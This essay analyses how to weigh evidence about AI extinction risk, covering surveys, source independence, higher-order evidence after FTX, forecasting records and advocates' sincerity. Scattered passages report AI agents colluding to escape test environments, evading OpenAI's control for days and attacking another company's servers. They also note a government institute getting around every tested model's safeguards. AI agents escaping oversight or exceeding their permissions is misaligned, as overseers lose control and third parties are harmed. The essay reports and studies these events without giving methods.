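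American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if she believed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company which had missed such warnings would admit it 30 percent of the time, and that a company which had not missed any would falsely confess 1 percent of the time. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30. The same technical report from OpenAI also makes a claim in the company's favour, that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. If a company would make that claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 45 percent of the time when it is false, the ratio is only 2. A reader should therefore give the admission much more weight than the favourable claim, even though both come from OpenAI.

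An admission has this force only if it could harm whoever makes it. Critics often suspect AI companies of talking about danger to advertise their power, and a company does get some advertising value from admitting that its models can hack. It gets much less from admitting that it overlooked warnings, which also invites lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reported that a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the attack and that California's attorney general had served the company with an investigative subpoena. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI gave up little by admitting it, but the missed warnings would have been much harder for outsiders to discover.

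Governments offer another check on the companies. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, some of them before release. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The second International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, reviews existing research and contains no new tests. It concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant ways. In the attack five months later, the agents escaped OpenAI's control for several days, but OpenAI regained it, so the attack doesn't refute this conclusion.

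### What rests on judgment

None of these records shows how likely a catastrophe is. To estimate that, a person has to judge how quickly AI will improve, whether anyone will learn to control it in time, and whether people could recover from a failure. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some insiders' estimates. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. They were partly answering different questions, but people with similar knowledge of the technology still disagree widely, so much of the difference must come from something other than the technical evidence. A reader who adopts one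 of these figures is relying on that person's judgment.

Researchers can disagree this much about far smaller questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to turn unpublished research questions into finished papers. Beforehand, twelve of the coauthors estimated the chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough to satisfy the researchers who had originally done the work. Two said 10 percent or less, nine said between 20 and 60 percent, and one said 95 percent. The original researchers rejected both papers. The coauthors could check their estimates almost at once, which nobody can do with a forecast of extinction. Checking a community's record on shorter-term forecasts is a partial substitute.

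Surveying many other researchers is another way to depend less on a few insiders. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, has done this four times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents answered at least 10 percent.

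The survey's obvious weakness is its sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Only 2,052 replied, about 10 percent, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. If every non-respondent would have given a figure below 10 percent, the roughly 760 people who gave 10 percent or more would represent about 4 percent of those invited, not 51 percent. This worst case is very unlikely, but the survey can't exclude it. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at such conferences.

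AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which is mostly about the 2023 round, makes a good case that the result did not come from worried researchers replying more often. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. People with so little interest in the subject probably did not reply in order to raise an alarm. This argument applies to the 2023 median, but not automatically to the later rise to 10 percent.

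Selection can greatly change a survey's results when nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked a similar question of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The different wording and the two years between the surveys explain some of the gap, but the audience was also self-selected.

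A less familiar problem is that a question's wording may affect the answers. The FAQ discusses an earlier experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that the many answers of 10 percent and above in its own survey are hard to explain as clumsy ways of writing tiny numbers. Both points are fair, but some doubt remains about what "5 percent" means to a person who has never had to bet on it.

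In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, without asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) sorts the 3,718 answers by topic. Only 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent mentioned alignment and control, while misuse and misinformation came up far more often. The team criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts replies that the team's survey had a response rate of just 4 percent. The team reports 7.6 percent, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, while 4 percent matches the 4,260 people whose questionnaires the team kept for its analysis.

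The two surveys conflict less than the argument between their organisers suggests, because they asked about different things. AI Impacts asked about something close to the AI risk claim, and O'Donovan and colleagues about something closer to the priority claim. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see. Neither survey shows that its respondents are right, but together they suggest that researchers outside the movements give the AI risk claim a good deal of support and the priority claim rather less. Even so, 72 percent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

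### Shared funders and old friends

Critics of the AI safety movement raise the serious objection that many of the supposedly separate voices belong to one circle. The Stanford Review, a right-leaning student newspaper, traced the circle's funding and personal ties in autumn 2026. According to the Review, METR started in 2022 inside an organisation founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, who had once shared a home with Amodei. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, is married to Christiano and used to work for Coefficient Giving, billionaire Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic organisation. Coefficient Giving is among Redwood's largest donors, as was Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The Review found similar connections at two nonprofits that helped organise an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies called for a slowdown.

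Christiano then personally warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Anyone following the news that summer could easily have counted the METR report, the open letter and Christiano's warning as three unconnected reasons for concern. The same circle was also prominent in Congress. The five witnesses Mowshowitz lists for a Senate hearing on rogue AI included METR's president, the head of another safety-testing organisation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for scenarios of AI catastrophe.

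The pseudonymous blogger DataRepublican, who set out to map the whole AI safety network, listed as one common complaint that AI safety work is "circularly financed". If the same donors pay the researchers, advocates and auditors, agreement among those groups may reflect the donors' views as much as the facts.

The arithmetic of the odds form supports this worry. Ten independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds on a claim by 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, all ten together multiply the odds by 2. Most real cases lie in between. For numerical estimates with equally large errors, statisticians use a formula in which r is the correlation between the errors of any two sources:

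effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent sources (10 / 5.5). A thousand would be equivalent to only about 2, because adding sources doesn't cancel the mistakes they share.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. The models therefore add almost nothing to those polls, however many of them agree.

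Shared origins matter more for some claims than for others. Friends with the same donor and reading list can easily make the same mistake about the probability of extinction, so ten of their estimates should count as perhaps two or three. They are less likely to make the same mistake about whether an agent broke into a server, because the server has logs and its owner can contradict them. METR and Redwood should still count as one source for the attack, since they carried out a single joint investigation. OpenAI is a better second source, because it had commercial reasons to make the episode look small and still confirmed the main facts.

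The Review itself accepts those facts. It says that more than 1,200 agents "colluded to escape" their test environments, and it objects to how effective altruists then used the episode. Its evidence of a planned campaign includes the 18 minutes between the Wall Street Journal's interview with Coxon and his own announcement. That timing suggests that someone planned the publicity, which is normal when people give interviews about a resignation. Some of the ties are also weak. The Review treats an account on the effective altruism movement's web forum as a sign of affiliation, and it counts Jason Crawford, best known for advocating faster technological progress, as an effective altruist.

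Disclosure helps, although it doesn't make a source independent. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and which many people on all sides cite, publishes a list of its donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who pays for much AI safety work, and a fund that the Review links to him. A reader who knows this can decide how far to discount Epoch's opinions, and can check its data.

Few sources are entirely outside the network. Hugging Face and CrowdStrike are commercial companies with their own reputations to protect. AI Impacts is part of the network, but most of the researchers who answered its survey are probably not. In the 2023 round, only about 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Cybernews, a news outlet, polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*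 reported that 30 percent of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. The poll was small and came from a single news outlet, but it did not depend on AI Impacts. The British institute is a government body, but it hired Irving in 2024, so it is not entirely separate from the network either.

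A reader who distrusted the whole network could ignore everything its members wrote. She would lose METR's account of how the agents organised themselves and most of the high individual estimates of extinction risk, but OpenAI's admissions and Hugging Face's post-mortem would still be enough to show that AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. To judge the probability of a catastrophe, she would have little besides the surveys, and she would have to decide how much weight to give the guesses of a few thousand researchers.

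## Misconduct as evidence that a community reasons badly

A reader who can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe herself has to decide how much to trust the estimates of people like Hubinger. Effective altruists misjudged Bankman-Fried, which is higher-order evidence about how well they judge AI. Philosophers disagree about how such evidence should affect a belief.

### A pilot short of oxygen

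In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, the philosopher David Christensen describes a pilot named Amelia who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Sitka, a little further than she had planned to fly. She reads her instruments, does a sum in her head and concludes that she has. Then she notices that she is at 11,000 feet in an unpressurised plane, where she runs a high risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that damages people's judgment while leaving them feeling fine. In fact, the thin air hasn't affected her, and her sum is correct.

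Christensen thinks Amelia should become less confident of reaching Sitka, even though the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. She can't use her sum to show that the air hasn't impaired her thinking, because the sum is what she has reason to doubt. He favours a requirement called Independence, which says that someone judging how reliable her own thinking is must leave out the reasoning in question. An effective altruist would break this rule by arguing that the movement's judgment must be sound because it was right about AI.

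How far her confidence should drop depends on how often pilots go wrong in such conditions. In a version of the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the instruments support the right answer to a degree of 99 percent, but pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. On Christensen's approach, the pilot should end up about 50 percent confident. A scandal is usually weaker evidence than this, because it only makes it somewhat more likely that a group reasons badly. Suppose the pilot sees a 20 percent chance that the air has reduced her to guessing, and would otherwise be right 99 percent of the time. Her confidence should then be

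0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.89

Christensen's earlier paper *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) gives the more familiar example of a hospital doctor who learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He becomes less sure of a diagnosis until he can recheck it, but he doesn't conclude that the patient is well.

### Whether a sound calculation keeps its force

Some philosophers think this lets sound reasoning count for too little. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly (2011) discusses two equally able people who study the same evidence and reach different conclusions. He rejects the "equal weight" view, on which they should move halfway toward each other. On that view, an agnostic who gives the existence of God a probability of 50 percent and an atheist who gives it 10 percent should both move to 30. Kelly argued in 2005 that how far each should move depends on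 whose opinion fitted the original evidence better. His later, more moderate view counts the disagreement as evidence too, but the original evidence always counts as well.

Kelly also objects that if self-doubt required people to ignore their original evidence, being rational would be too easy. Someone could reason very badly, lower his confidence on hearing that he might be wrong, and end up as rational as anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen replies that a person who got every step right is still more rational than one who reasoned badly and then corrected for it.

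Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, goes further and argues that a belief can remain rational even when the believer has strong evidence that it is not. She imagines a climber in the Himalayas who has checked her anchor and rope several times and then learns that she may be mildly hypoxic. There might be a rule that she should trust her checks less. But she could also get evidence that she is misapplying that rule, and need another rule to deal with that doubt, and so on. The regress stops only if some rule is immune to this kind of doubt, and if one rule can be immune, it is hard to see why the rules she used to check the anchor can't be. Lasonen-Aarnio adds that people who ignore such evidence are still "being unreasonable", because they show a habit of mind that tends to lead people away from the truth.

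Her argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete theory of rational belief, but it gives a climber no reason to skip another check before she puts her weight on the rope.

The dispute also matters less to bystanders than to the person doing the reasoning. Christensen points out that someone who could see Amelia's instruments and formula, and had no reason to doubt their own thinking, could stay fully confident that she has enough fuel. Lasonen-Aarnio may be right that a sound calculation still supports its conclusion, but a passenger who can't read the instruments doesn't know whether Amelia's calculation was sound.

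Most people who read forecasts about AI rely on the forecasters' judgment. The collapse of FTX gave members of the movement a reason to recheck their own reasoning, and gave readers who had trusted them a reason to trust them less. How much less depends on what the collapse revealed about the members' judgment.

### Cowen on the Future Fund

The economist Tyler Cowen gave an answer within days of the collapse, in Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk*. The Future Fund was FTX's charitable arm and paid for a good deal of work on AI risk. Cowen wrote that "Hardly anyone associated with Future Fund saw the existential risk to…Future Fund", although they were as close to it as they could be. His post is only a few sentences long, and it contains roughly this argument:

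1. The people around the Future Fund did not foresee its collapse, although they were very close to it.
2. People who miss a danger that close to them are probably worse than they seem at predicting dangers that are more complex and more distant.
3. Therefore their predictions of existential risk deserve less trust.

Cowen's argument is more careful than most of the attacks of 2026. He doesn't say that AI is safe, or even that the fund's estimates were too high. His advice concerns the priority claim, since he would rather invest in talent and good institutions than in refining predictions. He also says that many real sources of existential risk come down to hubris and human frailty, which is not reassuring about AI. If clever, well-funded people with little supervision can wreck a cryptocurrency exchange, similar people might also mishandle a dangerous technology.

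Many effective altruists thought that Cowen's argument confused two meanings of "existential risk". The term normally means a threat to humanity's survival, but Cowen used it for the bankruptcy of a fund. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a parody in which a reporter scoffs at a climatologist for forecasting temperatures as far ahead as 2200 when he couldn't foresee a mass shooting in his own neighbourhood. Nobody expects a climate model to predict a shooting, but the fund's staff claimed some skill in thinking about many kinds of neglected dangers, and this one threatened their own work. A fairer comparison would be a climate institute that built its headquarters on a flood plain and didn't buy insurance. Its models might still be good, but people would be right to question them.

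### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

The first premise accurately describes what happened, but it matters only if the people around the fund should have done better. Professional investors missed the danger too. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime effective altruist, considered this defence in *If Professional Investors Missed This* (2022), written less than a week after FTX filed for bankruptcy. FTX had raised about $2 billion from outside investors, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia and $100 million from a pension fund for Ontario's teachers. Kaufman accepted that this made it silly to call FTX an obvious fraud. The supposed red flags, such as young founders and an office in the Bahamas, were little more than reasons to look harder.

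But Kaufman thought the defence "lets EA off too easily", because the movement had more to lose than Sequoia, which makes many risky bets and can come out ahead even if half of them fail. The Future Fund was probably the movement's second largest source of money, and it was growing fast. The movement had also invested its reputation in Bankman-Fried, and Kaufman noted that this kind of investment, unlike an ordinary one, can end up worth less than nothing. Effective altruists could have hired an outside firm to look into FTX. Kaufman suspected that nobody did because the movement is a loose collection of people and organisations, none of which was responsible for doing so. He disclosed that FTX money may have paid part of his own salary, which, if anything, gave him a reason to be lenient towards those who took it.

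Forecasters did no better than investors. In early 2022, about 40 people on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, reportedly gave FTX about a 1 percent chance of defaulting on customer funds that year. The default doesn't prove that this was a bad estimate, because 1 percent events sometimes happen, but it favours a forecaster who had said 10 percent over the Metaculus crowd by a likelihood ratio of 10. Metaculus is also a weak outside benchmark, since many of its users come from the two movements.

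Most damagingly, some insiders had information that Sequoia may not have had. Many of the staff of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, left together in 2018, including several effective altruists. They reportedly complained that he took extreme risks and kept poor track of whose money was whose. Their complaints would have justified a close look at his later businesses, even though they didn't predict that he would steal from the customers of an exchange he had not yet founded.

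Some defenders point out that hardly any effective altruists thought to make a forecast about FTX, so they didn't make a bad one. That means FTX doesn't discredit the movement's forecasts about AI, which its members have worked on for years. But it leaves the movement open to the charge that it overlooks dangers. In September 2022 the Future Fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15 percent if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates. It offered nothing comparable for investigating where its own money came from, an example of how a community can welcome criticism on the subjects that interest it and hardly think about others.

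If so, the lesson for existential risk differs a little from Cowen's. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 30 that some unforeseen human activity would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. A community that overlooks dangers should perhaps raise that figure. It has much less reason to change its estimate for AI, because it has not overlooked that danger.

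### How much competence carries over

Cowen's second premise depends on a connection between judging a business partner and forecasting what AI will do, but these are largely different skills. To catch Bankman-Fried, someone would have had to insist on seeing the accounts, talk to former employees and suspect a generous friend. Someone forecasting AI has to study trends in computing power and test scores and understand how developers train the systems.

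The skills have something in common all the same. In both, it helps to consider unwelcome possibilities, and to listen to people who have left. Psychologists also find that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do somewhat better on others. A standard formula shows how much this should matter. If r is the correlation between two skills across a population of groups, and both skills are roughly normally distributed, then

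expected standing in the second skill = r × standing in the first

where "standing" is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose that r is 0.3 and that effective altruists are two standard deviations below average at judging business partners, which would put them in about the bottom 2 percent. The best guess would be that they are 0.6 standard deviations below average at forecasting AI, or at about the 27th percentile. Both inputs are invented, and the second is harsh. FTX was one episode in which professional investors also failed, so it can't show that the movement's judgment of partners is anywhere near that bad.

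The formula also assumes that nothing else is known about the group's skill at forecasting AI. Anyone who has seen the group's earlier forecasts can judge that skill more accurately from them than from a related skill. Similarly, a meteorologist's divorce might be some evidence about his judgment, but someone who has his last thousand forecasts has no good reason to consider it.

### Scoring forecasts

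The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Metaculus forecast of 1% on FTX scores (1 − 0.01)², or 0.98, almost the worst score possible. In a record of a hundred questions, it would add only about 0.01 to the average. A critic who judges the community by FTX alone is using one question out of what could be hundreds.

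A record can also show the direction of the errors. Christensen mentions someone who learns that his weather forecasts have been systematically too optimistic. That person should lower his estimate of the chance of sun tomorrow, even though he has learned nothing new about the weather. Hypoxia, by contrast, makes a pilot unreliable without making her optimistic or pessimistic. If the record showed that people who warn about AI had repeatedly predicted disasters that didn't happen, that would be a reason to lower their current estimates. A fraud doesn't show whether those estimates are too high or too low.

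The rationalist and effective altruist communities have a fairly good record on COVID-19. Effective altruist organisations had ranked pandemics among the world's most important problems for years. In late February 2020, about two weeks before the World Health Organization first called the outbreak a pandemic, the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich's essay "Seeing the Smoke" urged readers to prepare at once and not to worry about looking silly. On February 20, a panel of "superforecasters", people picked for their success in earlier forecasting contests, had given only a 3 percent chance that confirmed cases would exceed 200,000 within a month, which they did. But the rationalists were not ahead of the specialists. By mid-February Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, was already saying that the virus might infect 40 to 70 percent of the world's adults. Groups that always worry about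 pandemics also deserve less credit for being worried when one arrives than a group that is usually calm.

Forecasts of AI progress bear more directly on the question. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". He correctly predicted that chatbots would become popular, that companies would spend far more on training AI systems, and that models would do better by working through problems in steps. He also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened far less than he predicted.

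People outside the two movements have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who works on AI safety, hired professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best system to score about 13 percent by June 2022, and it scored 50. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it about 9 percent. On nearly the same question, Yudkowsky had given a probability of at least 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the standard. Yudkowsky, the most alarmed of these forecasters, came closest, though he too had thought it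 unlikely.

The failed predictions are serious too, and Yudkowsky made some of the worst. In 1999, aged about 20, he gave humanity no more than a 30 percent chance of surviving and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Ben Garfinkel, who also researches AI risk, collected this and other early errors in a 2022 post arguing that people in the movement deferred to Yudkowsky too much. Yudkowsky has long disowned what he wrote in those years. It would be unfair to treat an essay by someone that young as the considered view of a movement that barely existed, but his later warnings have the same form, and he is still the rationalists' best-known voice.

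Other members of the network have erred in the opposite direction. Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for AI transforming the world at around 2050. Two years later she moved her own estimate to about 2040 because progress had been faster than she expected.

Nobody seems to have scored the two movements' forecasts as a whole, so these examples are the ones people happened to remember, such as Kokotajlo's scenario among admirers and the nanotechnology prediction among critics. In these examples, people who worry about AI have predicted its abilities better than most outsiders have. Their few predictions of disaster by a particular date have been much worse. The AI risk claim depends on both kinds of prediction. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked its tournament's short-term questions, it reported no clear relationship between a person's accuracy and the probability of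 extinction they had given. A good record of predicting AI test scores is therefore a reason to take someone's forecasts of AI abilities seriously, but a much weaker reason to adopt their probability of extinction.

### Where distrust leaves an estimate

A reader who trusts the community less has to put more trust in something else. The usual alternative is the outside view, an estimate based on what other people think and on how similar predictions have turned out. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the word "guru" for an adviser to whom someone defers completely. Few readers treat effective altruists as gurus, and few should ignore them altogether. For everyone in between, a weighted average is a simple way to combine the two opinions:

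estimate = w × community's estimate + (1 − w) × outsiders' estimate

Suppose the community puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and outsiders put it at 1 percent. Before the scandal a reader gives the community a weight of 0.6:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%

Afterwards she cuts the weight to 0.4:

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%

She has lost enough trust in the community to favour its critics instead, yet her estimate has fallen by less than a third. If she stopped listening to the community altogether, her estimate would fall to 1 percent. Distrust alone can't take it any lower, because the critics don't think the chance is zero.

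The result depends somewhat on the method of averaging. Many forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives low estimates more influence. With the same weights, this method lowers her estimate from about 4.1 percent to 2.6 percent, a larger proportional drop but a smaller one in percentage points.

The outsiders' figure matters more than which method she uses. The median answer among researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey was also 10 percent, so if she chose them as her outsiders, moving weight from the community to them would not change her estimate. A critic who wants to lower the estimate because of a scandal therefore needs separate evidence that better judges give a lower number.

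If the community's members reason badly, reasoning well could as easily have led them to a figure above 10 percent as below it. Averaging also misses this, because it treats the 10 percent as a fixed opinion that deserves more or less weight. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, notes that higher-order evidence typically applies whatever a person believes. Amelia's altimeter reading would have been just as good a reason for doubt if she had concluded that she was short of fuel.

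The effective altruism community underestimated the risk of disaster at FTX. If it made the same error about AI, its estimate of the risk would be too low. A critic can answer that effective altruists overlooked the danger at FTX because they depended on its money, and that people paid to work on AI risk have a similar reason to exaggerate it. That bias would justify a lower estimate. But some of the same people have friends at Anthropic, or expect donations from its employees' shares, which gives them a reason to play down the danger from at least one AI company.

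## Whether advocates' conduct shows that they do not believe their own claim

Deciding how much weight to give someone's estimate of extinction makes sense only if the estimate is honest. Many critics doubt that it is, because of what the people giving the estimates do for a living. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who thought AI might well kill everyone would not build it, make money from it or carry on with ordinary lives.
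2. The leaders and staff of AI companies do all of these things.
3. Therefore they do not really think so, and their warnings must have some other purpose.

Critics disagree about why advocates warn that AI could destroy the world. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that these stories impress investors, while Sankar suspects they are a bid for power. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, reports a cruder argument that advocates are insincere, which is that a true believer would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

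Torres's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (Salon, 2024) contains the longest list of apparent inconsistencies. Tallinn called AI by far the biggest risk of the century, but he was an early investor in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Elon Musk signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and four months later announced his own AI company. Torres compares such people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. Torres believes they made the danger worse, but doesn't conclude that they are lying. In Torres's account, many of them expected somebody to build the technology eventually and thought they would do it more safely.

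### Other reasons to build what one fears

Premise 1 ignores disagreement about means. Imagine an executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if her company builds superintelligence first and 15 percent if a careless rival does. If she is sure that one of them will, she can believe her own warnings and still build it, because she thinks she is lowering the risk by five percentage points. Her opinion of the rival is convenient and may be wishful, but being wrong about the rival wouldn't mean she was lying about AI. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) sums up this reasoning as "The risk is the justification". Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, adds another possible motive, which is that some people building AI may hope superintelligence will make them immortal, in which case they knowingly accept the risk.

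A more familiar explanation is weakness of will. Most climate scientists fly, even though they know that flying warms the climate. One of them explained in Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* that young researchers need to present their work at conferences to get tenure. Another, Corinne Le Quéré, offers to speak by video, but organisers frequently turn her down. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might think she ought to leave but put it off for another year because of the salary.

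A speaker can also profit from a warning that she believes. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation seems able to handle routine tasks like email. Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, calls this "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but the commercial interest may still have shaped the belief. Prospect suggests that the industry spent years cultivating a myth about its own genius and has now come to believe it. If so, a reader should discount the industry's estimates for bias, even if they are sincere.

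### Leaders who warn and build

Some of the leaders' warnings are too old to be advertisements for the products they now sell, though the warnings may have helped to attract worried investors like Tallinn. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, and Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on the subject since at least 2008.

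Altman's beliefs are harder to judge. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quotes him saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. According to Smith, he has also put the risk of extinction at about 2 percent and, more recently, called it "big enough to take seriously". Someone whose answers vary this much may be guessing, joking or suiting his audience. But even his lowest figure, 2 percent, is a non-negligible chance of extinction, which is consistent with the AI risk claim. Amodei has repeatedly put the risk at 25 percent. To justify building AI by the executive's reasoning, he would have to think his rivals are very dangerous.

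In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport is very hostile to the companies but accepts that their staff believe what they say. He thinks the companies could stop developing the most hazardous kind of AI agent with almost no loss of projected revenue, and guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious hope of salvation through technology. If he is right about the revenue, greed is a poor explanation for their decision to continue. But he may be wrong, because investors are paying partly for what future agents might do.

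Building AI is therefore weak evidence against sincerity. Suppose that 50 percent of sincere believers would accept a job building AI if offered one, as would 95 percent of people who only pretend to believe. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which would lower a reader's confidence that a given leader is sincere from 50 percent to about 34 percent.

### The resignations of 2026

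Some employees did what a believer would do under premise 1. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his shares would have vested after six. He told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which could gain value if fear of AI helps sell it, but he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility in the same post. Robert O'Callahan, whose resignation thezvi reported, worked at Google on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and quit because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Safety researchers Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind. According to The Free Press Journal, Engels went to METR and cited a serious risk that current systems were not aligned well enough to improve themselves safely.

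These people may have got something in return. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Coxon said that he was leaving the industry, which rules out some of these rewards, though he could still write a book. Even so, giving up shares in a company that is heading for the stock market would be expensive for someone who was only pretending to believe the claim.

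Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gave Coxon credit for the shares but complained that his post contained no proof or specific examples. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, observed that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public. Both complaints are fair, but they are about whether his warning is well supported, and he is still a direct witness to what his colleagues believe. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted him as a witness but rejected his forecast.

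Coxon's testimony fits poorly with the marketing theory. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If the warnings were marketing, we would expect more alarm in public than in private. Coxon also does not accuse those who stayed of pretending. According to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026), he considers Anthropic's safety work sincere, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thinks it is inadequate to the pressure of competition. He shares Hubinger's view of the danger but disagrees about what to do.

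Mowshowitz also argues in his newsletter that if AI companies wanted to spread fear, they would not silence the people best placed to spread it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, interviewed current and former employees of AI companies about extinction, and most of those who spoke had already left. Mowshowitz says the companies discourage current staff from talking about it, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic.

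If his account of the pressure is accurate, this is good evidence against a crude marketing theory. It is weaker evidence against a subtler theory, that a company wants the warnings to come from its chief executive in a polished essay and not from a 27-year-old on X. Hubinger and Marks did speak freely, and Seymour assumes that Anthropic approved of Hubinger's post. But anyone who holds the subtler theory also has to explain why a company would want warnings that lead politicians to call for pauses just before it sells shares to the public. Big Technology concludes that if this is marketing, it is "a massive failure".

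### Conservation of expected evidence

Friedrich Spee, a German priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described in 1631 how their judges reasoned. The judges took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Some critics of AI risk advocates likewise count opposite kinds of conduct against the AI risk claim. When a believer attacks someone, these critics say that the belief breeds fanatics, and when believers live quietly, they say that the believers can't really believe it.

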